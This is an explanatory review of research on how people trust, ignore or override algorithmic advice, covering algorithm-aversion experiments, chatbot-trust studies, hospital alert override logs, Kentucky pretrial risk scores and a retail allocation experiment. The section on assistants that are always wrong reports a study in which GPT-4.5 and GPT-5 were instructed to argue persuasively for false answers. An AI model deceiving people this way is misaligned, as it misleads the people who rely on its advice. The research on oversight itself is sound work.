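- In Experiment 1, participants avoided an algorithm that made blatant mistakes. Increasing their expertise weakened this effect.
- In Experiment 2, participants decided whether to use a predictive model for numerical estimates. Blatant mistakes put them off more than equally large mistakes that were harder to spot.
- Experiment 3 directly repeated an influential earlier study of algorithm aversion, and suggested that blatant mistakes had contributed to its result.
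- Experiment 4 found the same pattern as Experiment 2 when a large language model gave advice on a reasoning task.

An obvious mistake can be a good reason for caution, because it may point to others that the person cannot see. But if two systems are equally accurate, the one with obvious mistakes may be safer to oversee, since a person can catch them. An overseer who switches from it to a system with hidden mistakes would feel more confident while catching fewer errors.

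Müller-Trede and colleagues also found that people avoided another person after a blatant mistake, much as they avoided an algorithm that made the same mistake. This conflicts with the idea that people always forgive humans more readily. In Study 4 of the 2015 studies, seeing the stranger's forecasts also significantly lowered confidence in the stranger. Those studies compared a person's mistakes with a model's different mistakes, so they could not isolate the effect of whether a person or a model made them. Prahl and Van Swol's experiment still suggests that people react more harshly to machines. The evidence that trust falls after visible errors is therefore stronger than the evidence that this fall is unique to machines.

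### People often start out trusting algorithms

In the control conditions of the 2015 studies of algorithm aversion, people chose the model more often than the human, so the studies did not find the general dislike of machines that the term can suggest. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) point this out in *Algorithm appreciation* and criticize later papers for citing the studies as evidence of a general aversion.

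In one experiment on how people use identical advice with different labels, 202 people estimated a person's weight from a photograph, received advice of 163 pounds, and could then revise their estimate. Some read that the advice came from an algorithm, and others read that it came from earlier participants. Both labels were true because the algorithm simply averaged other people's guesses.

The average weight of advice was 0.45 when the advice was labeled as coming from an algorithm and 0.30 when it was labeled as coming from humans. Even with the algorithm label, people relied on the advice too little. The person in the photograph weighed 164 pounds, and fully adopting the advice would have given a nearly perfect estimate.

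Logg and colleagues found the same preference for algorithmic advice when people forecast the popularity of songs and predicted romantic attraction. Researchers asked to predict the result of the attraction experiment expected the opposite. The preference weakened when people chose between an algorithm's estimate and their own, and when they had expertise in forecasting. Experienced professionals relied on algorithmic advice less than the general public did, which made them less accurate.

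These exceptions matter because many overseers are experts who compare an AI system's output with their own judgement. A radiologist may therefore be less willing to follow an algorithm than a student guessing a stranger's weight, even before either sees it make a mistake.

*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis in *Psychological Bulletin*, combines 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. People preferred AI to humans by an average of 0.27 standard deviations when they thought AI was more capable and saw no need for a decision tailored to the individual. When either condition was missing, they preferred humans by 0.50 standard deviations. The preference for AI was also weaker in studies that measured behaviour than in those that measured attitudes, so survey answers may overstate how much people will use a system.

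Results varied widely even when both conditions held. The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* gives a range that should contain the true effect in about 80% of comparable new studies, from a slight preference for humans (0.14 standard deviations) to a substantial one for AI (0.67). The researchers tested 13 characteristics that might explain differences between studies, such as whether the AI was a robot and how many people in the country used the internet, but not whether participants had seen the AI make a mistake. The meta-analysis is therefore more informative about people's initial trust than about how they lose it. Its most recent studies are from 2022, before most people had used an AI chatbot.

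### Cadets and the public

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 members of the public in nine countries. The members of the public were all aged 25 or under and had attended university. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most trials, an AI system or a human analyst then offered an identification, which the researchers made right or wrong at random. Participants could then keep or change their first answer.

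The researchers analysed the easier trials with AI advice, in which participants could verify the answer from the picture:

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Trials with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to follow wrong advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Did not switch to follow correct advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

Kahn and colleagues classify the second row as automation bias and the third as algorithm aversion. They conclude that both groups rejected correct advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice.

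The third row probably overstates how often people rejected good advice. The trial counts are close to what the design would produce if the researchers counted every easy trial with AI advice, including those where the AI agreed with the participant's first answer. In that case, a cadet who identified the aircraft correctly, saw the AI agree and kept that answer would count as rejecting correct advice. Kahn and colleagues also caution that people may keep their answer because they are confident in it, without actively distrusting the AI.

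Their comparison of how people responded to wrong advice is more reliable. After adjusting for background differences, they estimate that cadets followed wrong AI advice 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%. But the cadets may have been more reluctant to change any answer, since they switched about half as often overall. They had also done better in the practice trials, getting 77% correct compared with 52% for the public.

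However, the cadets did respond to information about the adviser. They switched in 8.5% of cases when they read that it had been extensively tested, and in 4.6% when they read that it was still being tested. The public switched at nearly the same rate in both conditions (11.7% and 11.4%). People who rarely switch can therefore still be paying attention, if their rate of switching changes with the evidence.

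Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the cadets' better results, but the study cannot establish this because the public took the survey in 2022, the cadets took it in 2025, and the groups differed in ways other than training. The study measured responses to individual recommendations and did not test whether an error made people trust the next recommendation less.

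### Assistants that are always wrong

Modern AI systems can argue for their advice, unlike the models in the 2015 studies. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people stop trusting a chatbot that repeatedly misleads them.

Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about subjects such as physics and probability. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers. In the first three experiments, the adviser was GPT-4.5, a language model from OpenAI. The researchers instructed it to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as possible, even when that answer was false.

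The first four conversations gave the assistant a track record: always right, right half the time, or always wrong. On the fifth question, the assistant always disagreed with the participant's original answer. The table shows how often participants ended up agreeing with the assistant on that question:

| Experiment | Assistant had always been right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
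| 1: conversation, with feedback | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: conversation, no feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: conversation, with feedback | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3: conversation, no feedback | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 3: one-line hint, with feedback | 25% | not tested | 6% |
| 3: one-line hint, no feedback | 19% | not tested | 16% |

When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they trusted an assistant with a bad record much less. Without this feedback, the assistant's record made no significant difference to how often they followed its advice on the fifth question.

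Experiments 1 and 2, with 123 and 128 students, used a fifth question on which the participant had been unsure. Experiment 3, with 420 students, was a harder test of the assistant's influence because the participant had answered the fifth question correctly and with great confidence (95% on average). On that question, the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. Among students who received no feedback, 48% of those whose assistant had been wrong on all four earlier questions still switched to the wrong answer.

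In Experiment 2, people without feedback rated the always-wrong assistant as more often incorrect than the always-right one, with average scores of 4.0 and 3.0 on a seven-point scale, but they followed both equally often on the fifth question. An overseer could therefore express doubts about an AI system in a survey and still accept its output.

Jones and colleagues found that trust generally started high and fell when people saw evidence of mistakes. They had expected people to begin cautiously and gain trust as the assistant proved reliable. In Experiment 1, the always-wrong assistant persuaded 56% of the people who disagreed with it in the first conversation and 35% in the fourth.

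This fall in trust was justified because the assistant was unreliable. The 2015 participants also saw feedback, but many turned away from a model that outperformed them. Feedback can lead people away from good advice as well as bad. It shows them that a mistake happened, but they still have to compare the adviser's whole record with the alternative.

Being able to argue seems to have helped the chatbot keep some influence despite its wrong answers. After four wrong answers with feedback, it persuaded 21% of people in conversation, compared with 6% when it gave only a one-line hint. Neither figure was clearly above what the researchers would expect by chance. Across Experiment 3, though, conversations persuaded people significantly more often than hints did (42% and 17%).

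Experiment 4 compared a newer model, GPT-5, with human advisers who had the same instructions to persuade. All participants received feedback. On the final question, 90% of participants agreed with GPT-5 if it had always been right, and 55% did if it had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The AI therefore lost more influence than human advisers did after a bad record, much as in Prahl and Van Swol's experiment, but it also had more influence to begin with. In first conversations where the adviser and participant disagreed, participants came to agree with GPT-5 83% of the time and with human advisers 50% of the time. Participants did not know in advance whether their adviser was human, although 94% of those advised by GPT-5 later identified it as an AI.

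These assistants were unusual because they were instructed to mislead people. The results are most relevant to overseers who rarely learn whether an AI system was right. Without feedback, people in these experiments kept using a bad system, whereas people in the learning trap don't return to a good one.

### What a short session can miss

All of these experiments measured quick reactions. Participants in the first 2015 study placed their bet after at most 15 practice forecasts, in a session of about 20 minutes. The West Point survey took cadets a median of 12 minutes. Jones and colleagues gave each participant five conversations, which in Experiment 1 lasted just over a minute on average. By contrast, a pharmacist may see alerts from the same software every day for years.

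A sudden loss of trust might not last. For example, a programmer might check a coding agent more carefully after a visible failure and then gradually relax. An experimental session that ended after ten decisions would capture only the extra checking. It would also miss a person whose attention declined slowly without any memorable mistake by the AI.

Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, separate the effect of advice at a given time into two parts:

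global effect = immediate effect + habituation effect

The global effect is the difference between people who have had advice on every decision so far and people who have never had it. The immediate effect is the change when people receive advice for the first time. The habituation effect is the further change that comes from having had advice all along.

Suppose doctors make the right decision in 80% of cases without AI advice, 88% when they first receive it, and 82% after months of receiving it in every case. If nothing else has changed, the immediate effect is +8 percentage points, the habituation effect is −6, and the global effect is +2. An experiment on the first day would measure a benefit four times as large as the one that remained months later.

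Running a trial for longer does not necessarily solve the problem. Many trials randomize, case by case, whether a doctor sees the advice. Doctors in these trials see it less often than they would after a full rollout, so they have less opportunity to get used to it. If they see it in half of all cases, and habituation is proportional to how often they see it, the habituation effect is −3 points instead of −6. The measured benefit is then 5 points, although it would be 2 after a full rollout.

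Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with changes in behaviour over repeated use. They propose a design in which some people always have the advice, some never have it, and the rest either start or stop having it at different times. Researchers can then compare long-term users with first-time users at the same moment. This separates habituation from other changes, such as a new mix of patients or doctors' growing experience. The design needs more participants than a simple trial, and it assumes that the algorithm stays the same throughout, but commercial AI products often change.

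A negative habituation effect does not show how people disengaged. Doctors might have begun to ignore the advice or to approve it without reading it, and either habit could make their decisions worse. Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviews to find out which happened, but people do not always notice when their attention has slipped.

Researchers could also compare how often doctors agree with the software when they see its recommendation and when the software records it without showing it. The second rate measures how often doctors would agree by chance or through their own judgement. Doctors who ignore the advice will agree with it about as often as colleagues who never saw it, while those who approve it unread will agree almost every time.

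## Hospital records of ignored alerts

Hospital records of how clinicians respond to alerts go back to at least 2000. They cover months or years of ordinary work, so they could reveal a slow loss of attention that a short experiment would miss. But they contain only what happened on the screen.

### From trigger to log entry

An alert appears when a clinician does something that triggers a check, such as opening a chart or signing an order, and the patient's data meet the alert's conditions. Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, describe one from a trial in 15 American primary care clinics. It appeared when a doctor opened the chart of a patient with chronic kidney disease whose systolic blood pressure was above 140, both at that visit and at least once in the previous two years. The window explained why it had appeared and offered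 orders for a blood pressure drug and a blood test, with the boxes already ticked. Doctors had to respond before they could continue:

- Accepting placed the orders in a basket, where the doctor could sign, postpone or cancel them.
- Overriding required a reason, which the doctor chose from a list.
- Deferring brought the alert back at the next visit and required no justification.

The database kept the response, the reason and the outcome of each order. Researchers could also see when a doctor closed the alert and then ordered the same drug elsewhere in the record.

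Alerts that block the screen are called "interruptive", and they are a minority. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) reports 51 million alert events in the Mayo Clinic's hospitals in the first half of 2023. About 93% came from alerts that either appeared without interrupting anyone or did not appear at all. Most published override rates are for interruptive alerts.

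The logs seem to record clicks accurately. Schneider, Punjani and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data for pharmacoepidemiologic research*, checked a Canadian hospital's database against patients' charts. They confirmed 57 of 65 sampled alerts, and the database had the correct clinician, minute and response for all 57.

Logs are weak evidence of whether anyone read an alert, and they often omit even the reason for overriding it. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports that clinicians at two Saudi hospitals overrode 95% of 4.4 million alerts and recorded no reason for 37.7%. The time clinicians spend on alerts is a little more informative. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* cites a health system where 53,106 interruptive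 alerts a month took up about 71 hours of clinicians' time, or roughly five seconds each. That is enough to recognise a familiar message but not to look anything up in the chart.

### Fixed rules and predictive models

Most override figures come from alerts that follow a fixed rule, such as a list of drugs that interact. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* describes a hospital that used a fixed rule to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages organs. An alert popped up whenever a patient met at least two criteria for widespread inflammation and one for organ dysfunction.

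The hospital replaced this rule with a predictive model, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS). The model combines laboratory results, vital signs, clinical notes and medical history into a risk score and displays an alert when the score passes a threshold.

The same conditions always set off a fixed rule, so clinicians can learn when its alerts are likely to be wrong, as with the warnings that do not apply to eye drops. A predictive model's mistakes are harder to learn from experience, so dismissing its alerts quickly would be riskier. High override rates for fixed rules are therefore poor evidence of how clinicians treat predictive models.

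### How often clinicians override alerts

Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies of medication alerts and found average override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. These are some of the rates they list:

| Alerts recorded in | Subject of the alerts | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| October–December 2000 | Drug interactions and allergies | about 91% |
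| 2001–2005 | Drug interactions | 72% |
| August–October 2002 | Drug allergies | 80% |
| November–December 2006 | Drug interactions | 69% |
| 2009–2011 | Doses for patients with kidney problems | 78% |
| November–December 2013 | Doses, duplicate drugs and interactions | 96% |
| September 2016–April 2017 | Doses in intensive care | 93% |

The rates follow no clear trend, and the studies differ too much in their alerts and settings to establish one.

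More recent override rates are at least as high. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) examined 101,492 drug-allergy alerts from 2023 at the University of Alabama at Birmingham's hospital. Prescribers overrode 98.9% of them, compared with 81.3% of all interruptive alerts there.

Prescribers overrode 98.5% of the alerts about potentially life-threatening reactions, such as anaphylaxis, and 98.9% of those about milder ones. Doctors told the researchers informally that they often expected the alerts and picked a meaningless reason for overriding them, such as the default. The similar rates and the doctors' accounts are both consistent with disengagement.

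However, most of these alerts were probably false, so a prescriber who carefully considered every alert would still have overridden most of them. Only 9.7% concerned the exact drug in the patient's allergy record, and the rest concerned related drugs. In 70% of cases the patient had already received the drug that set off the alert, and in 52% they had received it after someone recorded the allergy.

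At the Mayo Clinic, Al Wahsh and colleagues excluded drug-interaction and allergy alerts and still found override rates of about 95% for the most frequent interruptive alerts and 75% for the rest. Eleven of roughly 1,500 interruptive alerts accounted for nearly half of all overrides, so a hospital-wide rate can mostly reflect a handful of messages. The most frequent alert, which asked staff to verify which medicines a patient took at home, appeared 303,166 times in six months. Staff overrode it 99% of the time. An expert panel at the clinic explained that it interrupted doctors who opened the medication list before the pharmacists finished their part.

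Override rates can vary even more by type of alert than by hospital. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* describes a Chinese hospital that sorted its alerts into three levels. Mandatory alerts stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions they concerned, warnings stopped 54.2%, and reminders stopped 1%. The hospital's overall override rate therefore depends heavily on its mix of alert levels.

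### More reminders, lower acceptance

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) is the best-known attempt to measure alert fatigue in hospital-style records. It covers doctors and nurse practitioners at a network of health centres in and around New York City from January 2010 to June 2013. These clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies.

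The typical clinician accepted 19% of reminders. Acceptance was lower among clinicians who received more of them:

- With each additional reminder per visit, the likelihood of accepting any one of them was 30% lower (95% confidence interval 18% to 40%).
- With each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that were repeats, it was 10% lower (95% confidence interval 5% to 14%). A repeat meant the same reminder to the same clinician about the same patient within a year.

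These reductions are relative. If a clinician who averages three reminders per visit accepts 20% of them, or 0.6 per visit, a similar colleague who averages four would accept 14%, or 0.56 per visit. Near the study's typical volume of 3.2 reminders per visit, an extra reminder was therefore associated with slightly fewer accepted reminders in total.

Neither the number of patients a clinician saw nor the number of visits measurably affected how often the clinician accepted alerts. Ancker and colleagues therefore attribute the lower acceptance to complex visits and uninformative alerts rather than to the amount of work itself.

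Ancker and colleagues also tracked six new reminders to test whether clinicians accepted a particular reminder less often as it was repeated. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one, a flu vaccination reminder for patients over 65, and many of those patients had probably been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season. The test was small, and the clinicians were already receiving thousands of reminders a year, so they may have been paying little attention to reminders before it began. But Ancker and colleagues cite an earlier study (Embi and Leonard, 2012) in which doctors' response to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

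Clinicians may have accepted fewer repeated alerts for reasons other than fatigue. After overriding a reminder once, they overrode 87.9% of its repeats for the same patient. For drug warnings, the figure was 99.9%. Clinicians could produce that figure by dismissing every warning unread, or by deciding once that a patient can safely take two drugs together and seeing little reason to decide again at the next refill. Ancker and colleagues did not review individual alerts to see which were useful, and they caution that many overrides are appropriate.

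Drug warnings were less useful for measuring fatigue because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them, so the rate could hardly fall further. Nurse practitioners accepted 0.9% and physicians 0.2%. The researchers suggest that nurse practitioners may follow guidelines more closely or have less training in pharmacology.

Some staff stop using alerts without feeling fatigued. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, one participant said of the hospital's ineffective alerts, "we don't rely on those alerts, so there's no fatigue involved". A survey about fatigue could record this person as having no problem, even though they had stopped relying on the alerts.

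### Overrides with a plan

The blood pressure trial shows how an alert can influence doctors who override it. Between February 2021 and February 2022, the alert appeared 1,243 times. Doctors overrode it 59.6% of the time and deferred it 14.6% of the time. They gave these reasons for overriding:

| Reason | Times chosen | Share of all 1,243 alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Will repeat the blood pressure measurement | 283 | 22.8% |
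| Will review chart | 188 | 15.1% |
| Will discuss with patient | 179 | 14.4% |
| Other | 81 | 6.5% |
| Will order different dose | 11 | 0.9% |

In 89% of overrides, the doctor stated a plan. Samal and colleagues take this as a sign that doctors read and understood the recommendation but had good reasons to wait. Some doctors' typed comments support this in part. One doctor wrote that a patient had previously had a dangerous swelling reaction to the recommended type of drug, and another wrote that a patient's readings at home were excellent. But one comment was just "x", and in another a doctor demanded in capital letters that the hospital remove an alert that stopped the doctor from starting a visit.

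The stated plans are weak evidence by themselves because the software required a reason, and four of the five options were plans. Rechecking blood pressure is also sensible for almost any patient with a high reading, so a doctor could choose that reason without reading further.

The trial's comparison group provides stronger evidence, because the trial randomly assigned doctors either to see the alert or to have it run silently in the background. Among patients whose doctors could see it, 49.9% received care that matched the recommendation, compared with 34.6% in the silent group. Blood pressure also fell significantly more when doctors saw the alert. The alert itself probably caused these differences, and many doctors seem to have closed the window and acted on its advice later.

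In four cases, a doctor appears to have signed one of the alert's drug orders by mistake. These orders would have counted as successes in the log. One patient found losartan, a blood pressure drug, on their medication list and wrote to say they had never taken it. The doctor replied that there might have been a misunderstanding and removed it.

### Five years of painkiller alerts

If clinicians steadily tired of an alert, its override rate should rise. In *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, Massmann, Petry and colleagues (2025) studied alerts based on patients' genes at Sanford Health, an American hospital system. Some people have gene variants that slow the breakdown of ibuprofen and similar painkillers, which may increase the risk of side effects. When a doctor prescribed one of these drugs to such a patient,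 an alert explained the problem and proposed removing the order.

The researchers analysed 2,361 alerts from May 2020 to December 2024. Doctors overrode 40% of them in 2020, 36% in 2021, 34% in 2022, 38% in 2023 and 40% in 2024. The rate varied little and had no consistent trend. These figures do not rule out fatigue in individual doctors, since new staff could have replaced tired ones, and Sanford turned off the alerts in surgical areas in April 2023.

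Differences between specialties were much larger:

| Specialty | Override rate |
|---|---|
| Emergency | 4% |
| Hospital inpatient | 14% |
| Orthopaedics | 31% |
| Pain | 44% |
| Family and internal medicine | 52% |
| Rheumatology | 57% |

A family doctor renewing a prescription has different information from an emergency doctor seeing the patient for the first time. Doctors overrode 60% of alerts when the patient had taken one of these painkillers before, but only 4% when the patient had not. They were more likely to override an alert when the last prescription was more recent. Massmann and colleagues found that the odds of an override were 2.7 times as high in primary care as elsewhere, even after adjusting for earlier prescriptions.

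If a patient has already taken the drug without trouble, that is a reasonable but not conclusive reason to continue it. Its serious side effects, such as bleeding in the stomach or upper gut, occur mainly with high doses over a long time, so a patient can tolerate it for a year and still be at risk.

The 96% acceptance rate for first-time patients is also hard to interpret. The alert's default action was to remove the painkiller, and 81% of responses in this group removed it without adding a replacement. The doctors may have reconsidered whether the patient needed a painkiller. They may also have just clicked on the default, in which case the high acceptance rate would reflect the same inattention as an override rate near 100%.

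### How clinicians responded to predictive models

*Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS* (Henry, Adams and colleagues, 2021) studied the TREWS sepsis model at five Johns Hopkins hospitals between April 2018 and March 2020. The model's alerts do not interrupt clinicians or require a response. An icon appears beside the patient's name, and a clinician can open it, see which factors raised the score, and enter whether the patient has sepsis.

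TREWS flagged 31,591 of 469,419 hospital visits, and clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of the flagged visits, including 73% within three hours. Henry and colleagues report that clinicians using earlier systems typically responded to 6% to 45% of alerts.

A clinician who evaluates an alert has responded to it, even if they disagree with it. Clinicians confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated. If dismissed and unanswered alerts both count as overrides, TREWS has an override rate of 66%, similar to that of many fixed-rule drug warnings, but clinicians had opened most of the overridden alerts and recorded a judgement.

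Clinicians confirmed 71% of the evaluated alerts for patients who met the sepsis definition that the researchers later applied to the records. The published totals imply that they confirmed only about 25% of the others. If clinicians had clicked without thinking, they would have confirmed alerts in both groups at similar rates. The comparison is somewhat circular, because the definition relied partly on orders for suspected infection, which a clinician who believed the alert would be more likely to place.

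Clinicians were less likely to evaluate a TREWS alert within three hours when their unit had received many alerts in the previous day, which is consistent with alert fatigue. They were more likely to evaluate it in that time if they worked in the emergency department or had recently used the tool. They dismissed true cases more often in the evening and overnight, and when the patient lacked key symptoms of sepsis, even though an early warning could be most useful for those patients.

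The reported benefits are harder to attribute to the alerts. When a clinician confirmed an alert within three hours, the median time to the first antibiotic order was 1.85 hours shorter than when clinicians dismissed it or did not evaluate it in time. But a clinician who confirms sepsis already believes the patient has it, and would probably order antibiotics sooner with or without TREWS.

A related study linked prompt confirmation of alerts to an in-hospital death rate that was 3.3 percentage points lower after adjustment. Kshatri (2026) warns in *From AUC to Action* that this association does not prove the alert saved lives, since clinicians may confirm faster when a patient's condition is already clear. Unlike the blood pressure trial, neither comparison used random assignment. Johns Hopkins and two of the TREWS researchers are entitled to revenue from the company that licenses the system.

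TREWS had advantages that other models may lack. Clinicians received training before it was introduced, as well as weekly emails about its use. About a quarter of the patients it flagged met the definition of sepsis. Henry and colleagues contrast this with a widely used sepsis model for which only 2.4% of alerts were true. In *End user experience of a widely used artificial intelligence based sepsis system*, clinicians said they dismissed alerts because they were already evaluating the patient for sepsis or were not on the team responsible for them.

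Doctors agreed far more often with a model that predicts death. *We want them to trust us, but can we trust them?* (Saleska, Van Vleck and colleagues, 2026) studied alerts sent to hospitalists, who are doctors specialising in inpatient care. The alerts identified patients at high risk of dying so that doctors could discuss care goals with them. Between December 2020 and December 2024, doctors answered 1,830 alerts and disagreed with 15.7% of them. This figure excludes unanswered alerts, so it cannot show how many doctors ignored the model.

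Doctors disagreed more often when patients were younger or less severely ill, which suggests that many of them considered the individual patient. But their agreement did little to identify who would die within 30 days. Saleska and colleagues scored this on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Doctors' agreement scored about 0.55 to 0.57. Ignoring the doctors and raising the model's threshold from a 25% to a 50% risk of death scored about the same. All the patients had already passed the 25% threshold, which made it difficult for doctors or the model to tell them apart.

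When doctors agreed with an alert, they were much more likely to record a discussion about goals of care, refer the patient to palliative care or change the resuscitation instructions. Here too, agreement may not have caused the action, because doctors who already planned such a discussion had good reason to click "agree".

### Judging individual overrides

Researchers can learn more by reviewing overrides individually. *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* sampled 300 warnings about drugs that can harm the kidneys. A researcher compared each override with written criteria and the patient's record, a doctor reviewed the case, and a third reviewer settled disagreements. The reviewers did not know how often each prescriber overrode alerts.

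Poly and colleagues collected results from many such studies. Multiplying the override rate by the share of overrides that reviewers judged inappropriate gives a rough number of mistaken overrides per 100 alerts:

| Alerts | Override rate | Overrides judged appropriate | Mistaken overrides per 100 alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate drugs, hospital, 2009–2012 | 51.9% | 98.0% | 1 |
| Drug allergies, same hospital | 81.9% | 96.5% | 3 |
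| Drug interactions, same hospital | 68.2% | 62.0% | 26 |
| Doses, intensive care, 2016–2017 | 93.0% | 88.8% | 10 |
| Kidney-related doses, outpatients, 2009–2011 | 78.2% | 29.4% | 55 |

An override rate is a poor measure of danger. Clinicians overrode allergy and kidney alerts at nearly the same rate, but made about 19 times as many mistakes with the kidney alerts. The intensive care alerts had the highest override rate in the table but fewer mistakes than two of the other types.

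Inappropriate overrides can put patients at serious risk. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined drug-interaction alerts in primary care from 2009 to 2011, after the clinics had removed many unimportant ones. Doctors still overrode 60% of the alerts that remained. Reviewers checked 496 overrides by the 62 prescribers who overrode most often, and judged 68.2% appropriate. The other 158 exposed patients to risks that included sharp falls in blood pressure, heart damage and serotonin syndrome, a dangerous drug reaction. In the review by Poly and colleagues, all five studies that measured harm linked inappropriate overrides to more adverse drug events.

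These reviews count dismissing a false allergy warning as appropriate even if the doctor never read it, so they do not measure attention. The reviewers also relied partly on the reasons prescribers entered, which they checked against the chart. But a routine "will monitor" can be true simply because the hospital monitors everyone.

Xie and colleagues advise hospitals to track response times, reasons for overriding and patient safety as well as the override rate. The rate still helps identify alerts that need attention. When clinicians override an alert 99% of the time, either the alert is nearly worthless or they are missing something important, and reviewing a few dozen charts could show which. A sudden change in the rate can also reveal an unnoticed malfunction in an alert.

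## Court and company records of recommendations set aside

Reviewers usually have to read the patient's chart and form an opinion to judge whether a hospital override was a mistake. Court and company records sometimes allow a more direct test, because they can contain the recommendation, the person's final decision and what happened next, such as a missed court date or a week's sales. With the right comparison, researchers can estimate what would have happened if the person had followed the advice.

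### Kentucky's pretrial risk scores

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home before trial and whether they must post money bail to do so. Many states give judges a score that predicts the defendant's risk of misconduct before trial. A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider this score. For defendants scored as low or moderate risk, the default was release without money bail, and a judge who departed from it had to give a reason.

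Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) used records of more than a million Kentucky criminal cases. Judges changed how they set bail considerably when the state's risk assessment law took effect, but the share of defendants released before trial rose only slightly. Both changes faded over the following years as judges returned to their earlier habits.

Judges would produce this pattern whether they had stopped looking at the scores or had read every score and come to disagree with the default. Statewide averages cannot show which happened. Judges can also fall into the learning trap, because they may hear if someone they released as advised commits a crime, but they never learn whether someone they detained against the advice would have stayed out of trouble.

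Recommendations still influenced judges' decisions despite the drift. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Recommendations to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. If judges would otherwise have been lenient in 40 of 100 such cases, they would be lenient in 52 to 56 with the recommendation. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?*, an account of this research, that adding a recommendation changed judges' decisions even when the algorithm's prediction stayed the same.

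Albright suggests that a recommendation reduces a judge's liability for a mistake, because a judge who releases someone can point to the official advice if the person reoffends. Judges may therefore follow a recommendation because it protects them, even if they find it no more convincing than before.

### Whether judges' overrides improve on the score

Overriding a risk score is justified if the judge has important information that the algorithm lacks, such as how the defendant behaved in the courtroom. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) used data on bail decisions in one US city to test whether judges' overrides add this kind of information or bring back human mistakes.

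The main difficulty is that researchers can observe misconduct before trial only among people whom a judge released, so nobody can directly check a decision to detain someone. But when courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. Researchers can then use the behavior of people released by lenient judges to help estimate how those detained by strict judges would have behaved.

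Angelova and her co-authors found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random. Suppose the algorithm recommends releasing 100 people, 15 of whom would commit misconduct if released. A judge who detains 20 of the 100 at random will, on average, detain 3 people who would have committed misconduct and 17 who would not have.

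The other 10% of judges outperformed the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues found suggestive evidence that these judges made more use of relevant private information and reacted less strongly to striking details. A court that banned overrides would therefore prevent some good decisions along with many bad ones.

A random pattern of overrides could come from a judge who ignores the score or from one who studies it but trusts a hunch too much. At least some judges seem to know what the algorithm advises. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely just before the vote to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Release decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct before trial changed little. Judges who never looked at the recommendations probably wouldn't follow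 them more closely at election time.

Judges may also cite a score to defend a decision they reached without it. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), based on interviews with judges in four large US criminal courts, describes judges using scores selectively to justify punitive measures. A transcript in which the judge cites the score is therefore weak evidence that the score affected the outcome.

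### Fashion allocators and two algorithms at Tapestry

Companies are better places than courts to study overrides because they can run experiments on routine decisions. *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment at Tapestry, the company behind the fashion brands Coach and Kate Spade. The experiment compared how Tapestry's allocators, who decide which products to send to each store and how many, responded to two algorithms.

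For half of the decisions, allocators received recommendations from a simple formula, a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales. For the other half, a machine learning model made recommendations using 16 weeks of sales and other data, such as promotions and holidays. Allocators could see how the formula worked, but the model was hard for them to follow.

Allocators accepted more recommendations from the model they could not interpret than from the simple formula, and they performed better with it. Brown reports in *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms* that where the two algorithms were about equally good, overruling the simple formula led to more frequent stockouts, fewer items sold and lower revenue.

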